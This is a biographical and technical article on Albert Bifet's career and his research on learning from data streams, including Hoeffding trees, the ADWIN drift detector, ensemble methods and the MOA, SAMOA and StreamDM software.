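# Albert Bifet: career and work, from Barcelona to the University of Waikato's AI Institute

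## The posts he has held and the problem he works on

Albert Bifet is a computer scientist who works on machine learning from data streams. A data stream is a sequence of data that arrives continuously and is too long to store or read twice, such as the readings from an electricity network or the emails reaching a large provider. He designs programs that learn from this data as it arrives and must adapt when its patterns change.

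In 2026 Bifet holds posts in New Zealand and France. He is Professor of AI at the University of Waikato and director of Te Ipu o te Mahara, its AI Institute, according to the university's *Albert Bifet* profile. ELLIIT, a Swedish research network with a 2026 visitor programme at Halmstad University, lists him as both director of the AI Institute and a professor at Télécom Paris, an engineering school in the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. The Institut Polytechnique's own profile describes him as full professor and head of the Data, Intelligence and Graphs group.

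### Posts and dates

Bifet (2013) outlined the first half of his career on an opening slide of *Mining Big Data in Real Time*, a talk in Dortmund. Télécom Paris' *Albert Bifet* gives the month he arrived in Paris; Ciência Vitae's *Albert Bifet*, an entry in a Portuguese registry of academic CVs, gives the day his Waikato professorship began; and University of Waikato (2021) announced his directorship. The evidence for his time at Huawei is the address he gave on his papers. It appears in May 2014 on Puurula, Read and Bifet's *Kaggle LSHTC4 Winning Solution* (2014) and again on a 2015 workshop abstract, Bifet's *Mining Big Data Streams with Apache SAMOA*.

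| Dates | Post | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2009 | Doctoral student, Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC), Barcelona | Bifet, 2013 slides |
| 2009–2012 | Postdoctoral researcher, University of Waikato, Hamilton | Bifet, 2013 slides |
| 2011 to at least October 2013 | Researcher, Yahoo, Barcelona | Bifet, 2013 slides |
| By May 2014 to about September 2015 | Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, Hong Kong | Puurula and colleagues; Bifet, workshop abstract |
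| Since September 2015 | Télécom Paris | Télécom Paris |
| Since 4 February 2019 | Full professor, University of Waikato | Ciência Vitae |
| Since April 2021 | Director, Te Ipu o te Mahara, University of Waikato | University of Waikato |

On the 2013 slide, the Waikato and Yahoo posts overlap. The slide gives only whole years, one of them mistyped as "20011", so the overlap could be anywhere from a few days to nearly two years. The slide gives 2013 as the end date for Yahoo, but that is just the year of the talk. SFB 876, the Dortmund research centre that hosted him that October, introduced him as a current researcher at Yahoo Labs, so he left after that.

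He had a Huawei address by the following May, and he used it again in December 2014, in Bifet and De Francisci Morales's *Big Data Stream Learning with SAMOA* (2014). But De Francisci Morales and Bifet still gave a Yahoo address in Barcelona in *SAMOA* (2015), which they submitted in June 2014 and which came out in January 2015. SAMOA, a framework for stream learning across many machines, began at Yahoo, and authors often keep the address of the place where they did the work, so this is weak evidence that he was still employed there. The end of his Huawei period can be dated more precisely. Webis' *Albert Bifet*, a publication list, dates the 2015 workshop to 7 September, the month he joined Télécom Paris.

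He most likely joined the school in Paris as an associate professor and became a full professor between April 2017 and September 2018. The school's page says he joined "as a Professor", but it probably uses the word loosely or gives his later title. QCon London's *Albert Bifet*, a speaker biography, and CeMEAI's *Albert Bifet* (2017), a notice from a Brazilian mathematics centre dated 10 April 2017, both list him as an associate professor. The two texts are nearly word for word the same, so they probably go back to one biography that he supplied himself, and they count as one source. That source is still good evidence, because people seldom understate their own rank. By September 2018, O'Reilly's *Albert Bifet*, in the programme of a New York data conference, listed him as professor and head of his group.

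The ranking site AcademicInfluence.com, on its page *Albert Bifet*, credits him with a doctorate from Waikato and two earlier degrees from the University of Porto. His doctorate is in fact from UPC, where he wrote his thesis, *Adaptive Learning and Mining for Data Streams and Frequent Patterns* (2009). On his own slide, he also gives UPC and names his advisers there, Ricard Gavaldà and José L. Balcázar, with whom he was already publishing in 2006 and 2007. The Porto degrees are doubtful because the same site is the only source for them. Bifet has often written with João Gama, who works at Porto, and a program that infers degrees from co-authors could make such a mistake, but this is only conjecture.

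His two current posts have overlapped since 2019. In September of that year, seven months after the Waikato professorship began, O'Reilly still listed only his Paris title. He had kept his ties with Waikato while he was in Paris, and the QCon biography also lists him as an honorary research associate of Waikato's machine learning group. New Zealand's government paid for part of his return. The Tertiary Education Commission's page *Entrepreneurial Universities* describes a scheme that funded nine academic initiatives with links to industry, including his now-completed "Real-time Analytics of Big Data" at Waikato.

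### Learning from data that arrives only once

Most machine learning starts from a stored file that doesn't change and that the program can read many times. Télécom Paris contrasts this with Bifet's field, where a program has to use fewer resources and adapt as the data changes. The school's example is predictive maintenance, which uses data from a machine's sensors to detect the warning signs of a breakdown. According to the teaching page of the University of Waikato's *Albert Bifet* profile, a course on data streams that he taught in the first half of 2026 takes its examples from Formula 1 racing, electricity networks and news feeds.

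Three constraints define the problem. The program cannot store the whole stream, which may have no end. It can look at each item only once, and briefly, before discarding or archiving it. And the distribution that produces the items (roughly, how often each kind appears and which properties occur together) may change over time. Lecture slides from the IFCS conference, *DataStreams PART II* (2022), add that the program must be able to give a prediction at any moment, since training on a stream has no end to wait for.

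Bifet used a puzzle in the Dortmund talk to show that the first two constraints are less limiting than they sound. Someone reads out the numbers from 1 to *n* in shuffled order but leaves one out, and the listener has to work out which. The obvious method is to keep a checklist with one bit per number, which takes a million bits for a million numbers. The stream method keeps a running total. The numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so the missing number is that sum minus the total. For a million numbers, the total fits in 39 bits. Most questions about a stream can't be answered exactly in so little memory, and the usual compromise is to accept an answer that is, with high probability, within a small error of the truth.

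**Hoeffding trees** likewise learn from a stream without storing all of it. A decision tree sorts items by a series of tests. The example on Bifet's slides, in effect a small spam filter, first tests whether a message came by day or by night. It labels night messages "yes" and tests day messages for the word "Money". An ordinary program picks each test by going through all the stored messages. A Hoeffding tree, which Pedro Domingos and Geoff Hulten introduced in 2000, adds a test only when a statistical bound shows that enough items have reached that point in the tree.

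The mechanism runs on counts. Each leaf of the tree keeps a tally of how often each feature (the word "Money", say) occurs in spam and in honest mail, and throws the messages themselves away. From the tally the program scores every possible next test, typically by information gain, which measures how far a test reduces the uncertainty about the answer. It then compares the best test with the runner-up and splits only if the lead is larger than

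$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *R* is the range of the score, *n* is the number of items the leaf has received, and δ is the risk of a wrong choice that the user will accept. For a two-way question such as spam or not, *R* is 1. With a risk of one in a million, the threshold is about 0.26 after 100 messages and 0.08 after 1,000. A test that leads by 0.05 therefore wins its place after roughly 2,760 messages. Clear winners get in early, while close calls wait for more data. With high probability the result is the tree that an ordinary method would have built from the full data.

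Three Waikato researchers, Geoff Holmes, Richard Kirkby and Bernhard Pfahringer, refined the leaves in 2005, before Bifet joined them. A plain leaf predicts the class that has been most common there. Theirs also runs naive Bayes, a second predictor that adds up the evidence from each feature separately. The leaf tracks how accurate each has been and uses the better one.

**Bagging** trains many models on randomly reweighted copies of the data and combines their votes. If ten spam filters each learn from a slightly different version of the same mail, nine can outvote an error that the tenth learned from a few unusual messages. On stored data, the program makes each copy by drawing items at random with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. This requires the whole file. Bifet's slides describe a method by Nikunj Oza and Stuart Russell that avoids this requirement.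 When an item arrives, the program draws a random number for each model from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 and uses it as the item's weight in training that model. About 37% of the draws are zero, and those models skip the item. Over a long stream, this closely approximates drawing with replacement, and the program doesn't have to store the items.

Voting takes more memory and time. In a comparison on the same slides, a single Hoeffding tree was right 74.03% of the time and online bagging 77.15%. The tree used 0.01 RAM-hours and the ensemble 2.98, where one RAM-hour is one gigabyte of memory used for one hour. The ensemble therefore used hundreds of times as many RAM-hours to get about three more answers right in every hundred. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the application, and a stream learner on a small device may have to use the single tree.

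### When the pattern changes

Neither method, as described so far, deals with the third constraint. The mathematics behind the original Hoeffding tree assumes that the source of the data stays the same, and Domingos and Hulten left changing data for later work. A message from three years ago counts as much in a leaf's tally as one from this morning.

**Concept drift** is a change over time in the pattern that a learning program is meant to capture. For example, once filters catch the word "Money", spammers write something else, and a filter that was excellent in January lets their mail through in June. Bifet co-wrote a 2014 survey on adapting to drift with Gama, Indrė Žliobaitė, Mykola Pechenizkiy and Abdelhamid Bouchachia. It is his most cited work on AcademicInfluence.com, with 2,112 citations, though the site may be more reliable on papers than on degrees. The Dortmund slides outline two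 remedies. One leaves the learning program as it is and adds a separate change detector, which triggers a new model when something shifts. The other replaces the plain counters inside the program with estimators that follow the current value of whatever they count.

Drift also affects how one scores a learner. The familiar method, holdout, tests it on labelled data set aside beforehand. In a changing stream that data goes out of date, so a spam filter can do well on last winter's spam but fail on today's. In **test-then-train evaluation**, also called prequential evaluation, the program predicts each item's label before learning from it. A spam filter, for example, classifies a message, is scored against the true answer, and only then trains on that message. This removes the need to store a test set. The procedure assumes that the true answer arrives promptly, but users may flag spam days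 late or never. Bifet later studied delayed labels with Maciej Grzenda and Heitor Murilo Gomes in a 2019 paper.

Test-then-train turns the learner's mistakes into a stream of zeros and ones, and a rise in the error rate is a natural sign of drift. An average since the first day barely moves after a few years, so the error rate is usually measured over a **sliding window**, the most recent stretch of the stream. The window is kept in memory or in summary, and older items drop out. For a spam filter, it might be the last thousand messages. Mayur Datar and three colleagues showed in 2002 that a summary giving approximate counts over a window of *N* items can be kept in memory that grows only with the square of the logarithm of *N*.

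A user who has to fix the window's size in advance is guessing. Suppose a filter gets 10% of messages wrong, and then the spammers change tactics and the error rate jumps to 30%. With a window of 10,000 messages, the measured rate 500 messages later is still only 11%, since 95% of the window predates the change. A window of 200 messages contains only messages from after the change by then, so it shows a rate near 30%. When the error rate is steady, though, the small window is less accurate. Chance alone moves its measured rate by about two percentage points either way, compared with 0.3 for the large window, so a slow rise from 10% to 12% would be indistinguishable from noise.

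The right window size depends on how fast the data will change, which the user does not know when setting it. The right size may also change from one month to the next, so a size that works at first may stop working. ADWIN (Adaptive Windowing), the method Bifet and Gavaldà developed in Barcelona, grows and shrinks the window automatically, so the user does not have to choose its size.

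## The doctorate in Barcelona and the ADWIN method

Bifet developed ADWIN as a doctoral student in LARCA, UPC's research group on algorithms, complexity and learning. His thesis is dated March 2009, and his defence slides are dated 24 April. The first half of the thesis is about learning from streams that change, and the second is about finding recurring patterns in large collections of branching structures. Bifet's *Adaptive stream mining* (2010), a 212-page book from IOS Press, covers the same subjects.

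Gavaldà and Balcázar both advised Bifet, though short biographies often name only Gavaldà. The joint papers suggest that the two advisers divided the work by topic. Bifet wrote the ADWIN papers with Gavaldà, and a series on tree patterns, which began in 2007, with Balcázar and a third UPC researcher, Antoni Lozano. The division wasn't strict, since Gavaldà also co-wrote the papers that extended the tree-pattern work to data streams. In the acknowledgements, Bifet thanks Gavaldà for his time and for an ideal place to work, and Balcázar for pushing him to go further. Bifet continued to work with Gavaldà after the doctorate. His publication list at UPC includes the Chinese edition of a textbook on data streams that they wrote with Geoff Holmes and Bernhard Pfahringer.

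### How ADWIN sets its window

ADWIN works on a stream of numbers between 0 and 1, such as a spam filter's mistakes (1) and correct answers (0). It adds each new number to a window, then compares the averages of the older and newer parts for every way of splitting the window in two. If the averages differ by more than a threshold at any split, ADWIN drops the oldest item and checks again, repeating until no split shows such a difference. Dropping items also signals that the data has changed. ADWIN uses the average of the remaining numbers as its estimate of the current error rate.

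The pseudocode on Bifet's 2013 slides has the stopping condition the wrong way round. A program that followed it literally would go on dropping items until every pair of averages *did* differ. Chapter 4 of the thesis has the correct version, along with the threshold:

$$\varepsilon_{cut} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\,\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}$$

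Here *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of items in the older and newer parts, *n* is their sum, and δ is the risk of a false alarm the user will accept. The formula applies the Hoeffding bound, which also governs splits in a Hoeffding tree, to two averages at once. The value of *m* depends mostly on the shorter part. With 10,000 old items and 50 new ones, *m* is just under 50, so the many old items can't compensate for having so few new ones. The *n* inside the logarithm makes each test stricter because the program tests many splits, and among a thousand comparisons a few will look odd by chance.

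The slides use the string 101010110111111 as an example. Split after the ninth bit, it has an average of 5/9 on the left and 1 on the right, and the slide marks this as a change. Under the thesis's bound it would not count as one, because with δ = 0.05 the threshold for that split is about 0.99 and the averages differ by only 0.44. In a window this short, only a complete switch from zeros to ones (or back) near the middle would trigger a cut. The slide is best read as an illustration of the procedure. If the window were seven times as long, with the same proportions and averages, the threshold would drop to 0.42 and the program would cut.

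Larger samples make the test much more sensitive. For example, if the older half of a 1,000-item window averages 0.5 and the newer half averages 0.8, the threshold is about 0.15. The gap of 0.3 exceeds it, so the program starts dropping old items.

By the same arithmetic, when the filter's error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 10,000 messages, the gap crosses the threshold about 175 messages later on average. The program then drops old messages until the difference is no longer significant, which leaves roughly 700 of them, and drops the rest as more new messages arrive.

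Slow or slight changes take far longer. For a rise from 10% to 12%, the bound requires about 40,000 messages on each side of the change. Part of the trouble is that Hoeffding's bound assumes the worst about how widely the numbers scatter, and a stream that is mostly zeros scatters much less than that. For practical use the thesis therefore gives a second threshold, which includes the variance σ² that the program measures in the window:

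$$\varepsilon_{cut} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\sigma^2 \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

With this version, about 16,000 messages on each side are enough. But the formula relies on averages following a bell curve, an approximation that is least accurate in small windows.

### What the theorem guarantees

Bifet and Gavaldà proved two guarantees for ADWIN. The first limits false alarms. If the true average has stayed constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at a given step is at most δ. The second limits missed changes. If the true averages of the two parts differ by more than twice the threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part or something shorter. For the jump from 10% to 30%, the second guarantee applies after about 730 messages, although ADWIN would usually detect the change well before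 that.

The first guarantee applies to each step separately, so at δ = 0.05 it would permit 500 false alarms in 10,000 steps. The real number should be far lower, since the bound is a worst case, but users still tend to choose a much smaller δ. Both guarantees also assume that the items are independent, and many real streams violate that assumption. If electricity is expensive at noon, it will probably still be expensive at half past twelve, and a run of similar values can look like a change. The user no longer has to choose a window size but must still choose δ, so Bifet's statement on the slides that no parameters need to be set in advance is nearly right. Choosing δ is easier than choosing a window size, because a user can decide how many false alarms are tolerable without knowing how fast the data will change.

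### Compressing the window

Stored item by item, a window of a million numbers would take a million entries, and each new arrival would mean checking a million splits. ADWIN instead keeps a summary made of buckets, an adaptation of the sliding-window counts of Datar and colleagues. Each bucket records how many items it covers and how many of them are ones. The slides show a 14-bit window in five buckets:

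| Stretch of the stream, oldest first | 1010101 | 101 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones in the bucket | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Items in the bucket | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The number of ones in a bucket is always a power of two. When too many buckets of one size pile up, the program merges the two oldest into one of the next size, so it keeps recent data in finer detail than old data. If the program allows five buckets of each size, a window of a million items needs at most about 90 buckets. Memory grows only with the logarithm of the window's length, and so does the time per item, because the program checks only the splits between buckets. The program loses precision about where an old change took place, but this rarely matters because it is about to discard that part of the window anyway.

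### Testing it inside a classifier

Bifet and Gavaldà first published ADWIN in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007), where they tried it with naive Bayes, both as a separate change detector and in place of the classifier's counters. When ADWIN replaces the counters, each estimate, such as how often "Money" appears in spam, has its own window. The window can be long for a word whose use is stable and short for one that spammers have just dropped.

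They ran both versions on artificial data, in which the boundary between two classes slowly rotates, and on Electricity, a set of 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales power market, where the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. They reported good results compared with fixed windows and with DDM, an earlier detector by João Gama and colleagues that raises an alarm when the error rate climbs too far above its lowest level.

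The artificial data is the stronger evidence because the experimenters know that the pattern changes and how. The Electricity dataset has turned out to be a poor test. Indrė Žliobaitė showed in 2013 that always repeating the previous label, without learning anything, gets about 85% of the labels right. An adaptive method can therefore score well on such data by relying on recent examples, whether or not it has detected a change.

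The thesis then extends the method to trees. Bifet and Gavaldà (2009), in *Adaptive learning from evolving data streams*, presented the Hoeffding Window Tree, which learns from a sliding window, and the **Hoeffding Adaptive Tree**, which replaces the counts in an ordinary Hoeffding tree with estimators such as ADWIN. The adaptive tree doesn't have to store a window of examples, since the estimators already hold the statistics it needs. A change detector at each internal node monitors the error rate of the branch below. If the error rate rises, the program grows an alternative branch from new data while the old one keeps making predictions, and swaps them once the alternative is more accurate. A spam filter could replace the part of its tree that depends on "Money" and keep the rest.

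Bifet and Gavaldà compared their new trees with CVFDT, an earlier adaptive version of the Hoeffding tree by Geoff Hulten, Laurie Spencer and Pedro Domingos. CVFDT also grows alternative branches, but the user has to fix the size of its window and how often it checks for a better branch. Besides artificial streams, the experiments used two public datasets: Adult, with almost 49,000 census records, and Poker-Hand, with about a million hands of cards. Neither has much drift, so Bifet and Gavaldà created some by sorting Adult by level of education and Poker-Hand by its first attribute. The new trees never did worse than CVFDT and in some cases did much better. Sorting is a crude way to create drift, because it changes which kinds of people or hands appear but leaves the underlying rule mostly unchanged. The result still supports the main claim, that the tree doesn't require the user to guess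 how fast the data will change.

### Closed trees

The second half of the thesis deals with data in the form of trees, such as web pages, XML documents or discussion threads. A pattern is *frequent* if it occurs in at least some minimum number of the trees, and *closed* if no larger pattern containing it occurs in just as many. Suppose a forum has three threads, and the opening message has exactly two replies in one and more than two in the others. "A message with one reply" and "a message with two replies" both occur in all three threads. The first pattern is therefore not closed, and a program can leave it out without losing information, because its count follows from that of the larger pattern. Bifet and his co-authors worked out efficient ways to test whether one tree contains another and to list only the closed patterns, both when the order of branches matters and when it doesn't. According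 to *Adaptive Stream Mining*, MOA's web page about the book, he developed one method for streams that only adds new data, one that uses a sliding window and one that adapts to change. Bifet and Gavaldà's *Adaptive XML Tree Classification on Evolving Data Streams* (2009) combines the two halves of the thesis by using closed trees as the features from which a stream classifier learns, which keeps the number of features down.

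### ADWIN against other detectors

Researchers long compared drift detectors much as the thesis did, by attaching each one to a classifier and seeing which combination was most accurate. Bifet later argued against this practice in *Classifier Concept Drift Detection and the Illusion of Progress* (2017), showing that a fake detector, which ignores the data and resets the classifier at regular intervals, can also raise accuracy. Frequent resets help when neighbouring items resemble each other, even if nothing has changed. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) goes further and argues that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. Its experiments compare resets triggered by detectors, including ADWIN, which was chosen for its popularity, with periodic resets and with learners that have no detector.

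The alternative is to score the alarms themselves, which requires knowing when the drift happened. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, which Bifet co-wrote, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) insert drift into real data at a known point. They shuffle a dataset to remove any existing drift, pick a random moment in the second half, and alter everything after it in one of four ways: they discard items in which some feature is above its median (feature filtering), reorder the features (feature permutation), thin out one class (class prior), or give one class the label of another (class swap). An alarm counts as correct if it comes within a set number of items of the end of the change, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. They repeat this 50 times for each type of drift on each of seven datasets, with a Hoeffding tree as the classifier.

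The table compares ADWIN with SEED and STEPD, the two strongest all-round detectors. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that were correct with the share of drifts it caught, and a perfect score is 1. Each rank is a detector's average place among 14 detectors, and lower is better.

| Type of drift | ADWIN, F1 (abrupt) | SEED, F1 (abrupt) | STEPD, F1 (abrupt) | ADWIN, rank (abrupt) | ADWIN, rank (gradual) |
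|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature filtering | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Feature permutation | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 7.6 | 11.2 |
| Class prior | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Class swap | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

Averaged over the four types, ADWIN ranks third on abrupt drift and ninth on gradual drift, which is respectable for a method from 2007 but clearly behind the leaders. Cerqueira and colleagues also count ABCD among the best overall. Their ranks support this for permutations and label swaps, but ADWIN does better than ABCD on the other two types. Marco Heyden, one of the five authors, helped develop ABCD. Bifet has an interest in ADWIN doing well, which makes its middling result more believable.

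Two of the three methods that the paper singles out resemble ADWIN. SEED, from a group of New Zealand researchers, also compares older and newer parts of a window, but it divides the window into blocks of fixed size and merges similar neighbours. ABCD also adapts its window, using a bound that takes variance into account. STEPD is simpler. It compares recent accuracy with accuracy over the whole period before. ADWIN's practical advantage used to be that it needed little tuning. SEED has four settings to ADWIN's one, but it did no better after tuning than with its defaults, so ADWIN has little advantage over SEED in this respect. Much of STEPD's good performance, however, came from tuning.

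All the scores are low, and ADWIN's are especially low when drift is gradual. In those tests it caught between 10% and 34% of the changes, depending on the type of drift, and only 3% to 10% of its alarms were correct. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers false alarms only while the true average stays constant, because a classifier's error rate seldom stays constant. The rate falls as the tree learns, and ADWIN reacts to falls as well as rises. The test program also keeps training the same tree after an alarm, so the error rate keeps changing as the tree recovers. Each run contains only one real change, so a few such alarms can lower the score sharply. This probably explains only part of the result, since SEED monitored the same kind of error stream and was right more often.

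The choice of classifier also makes a large difference. On Electricity with swapped labels, ADWIN's F1 was 0.19 with a Hoeffding tree and 0.68 with OzaBoost, a method that combines many models and gives more weight to the items they get wrong. SEED scored higher with both, at 0.54 and 0.82. Shuffling makes the items nearly independent, as ADWIN's theory requires, so ADWIN may perform better on the benchmark than it would on a live stream. How best to run such tests is still an open question, and another proposal, *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, appeared in November 2026.

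Some of ADWIN's limits follow from its design. It tracks only an average, so it misses changes that leave the average the same. If a sensor that always reads 0.5 starts to alternate between 0 and 1, ADWIN won't react. When it monitors errors, it also needs the true labels, which may come late or never. STUDD, which Bifet developed with Vitor Cerqueira, Heitor Murilo Gomes and Luis Torgo, avoids this need by training a second model to imitate the first and detecting when the imitation fails. In the 2026 benchmark, STUDD used ADWIN for this detection. It ranked ahead of ADWIN with labels on gradual feature filtering (4.2 against 6.0) but did poorly on abrupt label swaps, as one would expect of a method that doesn't use labels.

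ADWIN is also limited by speed. Even with buckets, each new item can trigger a series of comparisons that the program must finish before it takes the next item. In *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*, Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues identified the bottlenecks and spread the work over parallel processes. Their versions ran about a hundred times as fast as the original implementation, enough to handle streams of millions of items per second.

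## Software for data streams at Waikato, Yahoo, Huawei and Télécom Paris

MOA (Massive Online Analysis), Waikato's open-source software for learning from data streams, existed before Bifet arrived. Its first public release came out in November 2007, the same month Richard Kirkby finished his doctoral thesis on Hoeffding trees at Waikato. In *New Ensemble Methods For Evolving Data Streams* (2009), Bifet, Geoff Holmes and colleagues credited the program to Holmes, Kirkby and Bernhard Pfahringer. Kirkby's thesis argued that stream learners should be judged on memory and speed as well as accuracy, and MOA measures all three.

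MOA is closely related to WEKA, Waikato's toolkit for stored data, which Ian Witten started in 1993. Both represent each item as a row of numbers, and both are named after flightless New Zealand birds, though the moa is extinct. To add a classifier, a programmer writes one function to reset the model, one to train it on a single item and one to return its votes. MOA supplies the streams, runs the test-then-train evaluation and records the results.

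Bifet's part began in 2009 with concept drift, while he was still giving UPC as his address. With the real datasets of the time, nobody knew when drift occurred or whether it occurred at all. He and his co-authors therefore gave MOA a way to build artificial streams that change at a known point. The program draws each item from either an old source or a new one, and the probability that it uses the new one at time *t* is

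$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(t-t_0)/W}}$$

where *t*₀ is the midpoint of the change and *W* is its length. Suppose spammers change tactics around message 10,000 and *W* is 1,000. The new tactics then account for 12% of messages at message 9,500, half at 10,000 and 88% at 10,500. A small *W* makes the change abrupt and a large one makes it gradual.

The 2009 paper also argued that researchers should test stream learners on tens of millions of items, under explicit memory limits. Its experiments used up to ten million items of artificial data, but the largest of its original real datasets had one million.

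### Ensembles that replace their worst member

Online bagging cannot detect drift, so its models can all go out of date together. The 2009 paper introduced **ADWIN Bagging**, which uses an ADWIN detector to monitor each model's error rate. When any detector finds a change, the program removes the model with the highest error rate, even if another model's detector found the change, and starts a new one. *Ensemble Methods*, a chapter of a 2018 textbook that Bifet co-wrote, calls this strategy "replace the loser".

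One of the artificial streams in the 2009 tests consisted of points scattered around 50 slowly moving centres. Ordinary bagging with ten trees labelled 71.08% of the points correctly and used 106 megabytes of memory. ADWIN Bagging labelled 85.23% correctly and used 0.26 megabytes. It used so much less memory because an outdated tree keeps adding branches to fit new data on top of old, while a replacement starts small. When the centres stood still, both methods got about 95% right and used similar amounts of memory. ADWIN Bagging did worse than ordinary bagging on Poker-Hand, at 84.84% against 87.36%, presumably because it discarded trees that were still useful.

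The same paper proposed a rival method that uses no change detector. Each tree's size limit is twice that of the one before, and a tree that exceeds its limit loses some or all of its branches. Smaller trees are therefore cut back more often and reflect recent data, while larger ones also reflect older data. The best version of this method came first on five of the twelve datasets, and ADWIN Bagging came first on four.

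**Leveraging Bagging**, which Bifet, Holmes and Pfahringer introduced in 2010, keeps the replacement rule but raises the mean of the random Poisson weights from 1 to, typically, 6. Each model then counts an item six times on average and skips only about one item in 400.

Bifet's 2013 slides compare the methods by cost and accuracy. Here they are in order of cost, cheapest first:

| Method | RAM-hours | Accuracy |
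|---|---|---|
| Single Hoeffding tree | 0.01 | 74.03% |
| Fast Leveraging Bagging | 0.87 | 80.77% |
| ADWIN Bagging | 1.48 | 79.24% |
| Online bagging | 2.98 | 77.15% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 20.17 | 85.54% |
| Leveraging Bagging with random output codes | 22.04 | 85.37% |

The slide doesn't show which data the figures come from. They are probably averages from the 2010 experiments, which used artificial and real streams of up to ten million items.

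ADWIN Bagging is more accurate than online bagging and uses half as many RAM-hours. Leveraging Bagging cuts the error rate from about 21% to 14%, but it needs about 14 times as many RAM-hours as ADWIN Bagging. The 20 RAM-hours it uses cost little on a rented server, and an email provider would probably pay for the extra accuracy.

The fast version is the better choice when resources are short, since it beats ADWIN Bagging on both measures. It gives an item a weight of 1 if the model misclassifies it and *e*/(1 − *e*) if the model classifies it correctly, where *e* is the error rate. At an error rate of 20%, a correctly classified item counts a quarter as much as a misclassified one.

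With random output codes, each model learns a random division of the classes into two groups, so that different models make different mistakes. In the table, using these codes slightly lowered accuracy and took slightly more computing resources, which suggests that the gain comes from the heavier weights.

Faster tree growth is a more likely explanation for that gain than diversity among the models, which Bifet and his co-authors credited. Diversity is a doubtful explanation because the weights vary less relative to their size when the mean is 6 (a standard deviation of 41% of the mean, against 100%). A tree that counts every message six times passes the Hoeffding threshold after a sixth as many messages, so it chooses a test that leads by 0.05 after about 460 messages instead of 2,760. Strictly, this breaks the guarantee behind the bound, since six copies of a message contain no more information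 than one. In these experiments, early growth was apparently worth the risk of some bad splits.

### A baseline that learns nothing

In 2013 Bifet co-wrote *Pitfalls in benchmarking data stream classification and how to avoid them*, which showed that neighbouring items in some of the real data used for such comparisons often have the same label, and that the usual tests ignored this. A program that only repeats the last label can therefore beat many serious classifiers. Such a program gets 85% on the Electricity data. In the 2009 tests, ADWIN Bagging got 84.15% on that data, and only two of the 18 methods did better than 85%.

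The paper proposed a score that takes this trivial program as its zero point:

$$\kappa_{temporal} = \frac{p - p_{repeat}}{1 - p_{repeat}}$$

Here *p* is the classifier's accuracy and *p*ᵣₑₚₑₐₜ is the accuracy of repeating the last label. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that does worse than repetition scores below zero. ADWIN Bagging's score on Electricity is about −0.06.

The formula adapts an older statistic, kappa, which is zero for a classifier that does no better than guessing at random in the right class proportions. Bifet and Eibe Frank had recommended kappa for streams of tweets in 2010, because accuracy is misleadingly high when one class is much more common than the other. If a classifier is right 85% of the time and the random guesser 71%, kappa is only 0.48. But ordinary kappa does not reveal the Electricity problem, since repeating the last label also does much better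 than random guessing. A later paper from the same group, *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, combined the two scores so that a classifier has to beat both baselines.

The 2013 paper's other proposal was a wrapper that adds recent labels to each item as extra features, so that any classifier can use them. This works only if the true label arrives before the next prediction, as it does with electricity prices but not with a spam filter whose users flag messages days later.

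None of this undermines the results on the artificial stream with moving centres, because MOA draws each point independently, so repeating the last label gains nothing. The case for ADWIN Bagging therefore rests mainly on artificial data, where the experimenters also chose the kind of drift.

### SAMOA: one tree on several machines

MOA runs on a single computer. At Yahoo Labs in Barcelona, Bifet and Gianmarco De Francisci Morales started SAMOA (Scalable Advanced Massive Online Analysis) for streams too large for one machine. In his 2013 slides, Bifet described it as MOA plus S4 or Storm, two systems that pass messages between machines, with SAMOA adding the learning algorithms. A developer writes an algorithm once, as a series of connected steps, and SAMOA translates it for whichever system the user runs. By 2015 Bifet was presenting it with Flink, Storm and Samza.

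SAMOA's **Vertical Hoeffding Tree** divides the features, in this case words, among several machines. Another machine, the aggregator, holds the tree. When a message arrives, the aggregator finds the leaf where it belongs, splits it into words and sends each word to the machine that counts it. With 10,000 words and ten counting machines, each keeps counts for 1,000 words. Sending different messages to different machines would be the simplest way to share the work, but each machine would then need its own counts for every word at every leaf, and the total memory would grow with the number of machines.

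Once a leaf has received enough messages, the aggregator requests the best tests from the other machines. Each machine returns its top two, because the best test and the runner-up may both be on the same machine. The aggregator picks the best two overall and applies the Hoeffding bound as usual. Waiting for the replies delays the tree's learning slightly, and every message still passes through the aggregator. The method is therefore most useful for data with many features, such as text. Data with only a handful of features, such as the Electricity data, leaves almost no work to divide among the machines.

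SAMOA entered the Apache Software Foundation's incubator, a trial stage for new projects, but never became a full Apache project, and the foundation eventually retired it.

### StreamDM and a faster tree for Huawei

StreamDM, a library for stream learning on many machines, came from Bifet's time at Huawei. Huawei Noah's Ark Lab names itself as the developer on the project's web page, *streamDM*, and Bifet, Maniu and colleagues wrote in *StreamDM* that they drew on their experience there. They listed the library in a software directory on 28 April 2015, about five months before Bifet moved to Paris (Bifet, Maniu and colleagues, 2015). Development continued after the move, since O'Reilly's programme for a 2018 talk by Bifet and Heitor Murilo Gomes credits both Huawei and Télécom ParisTech, as the school was then called.

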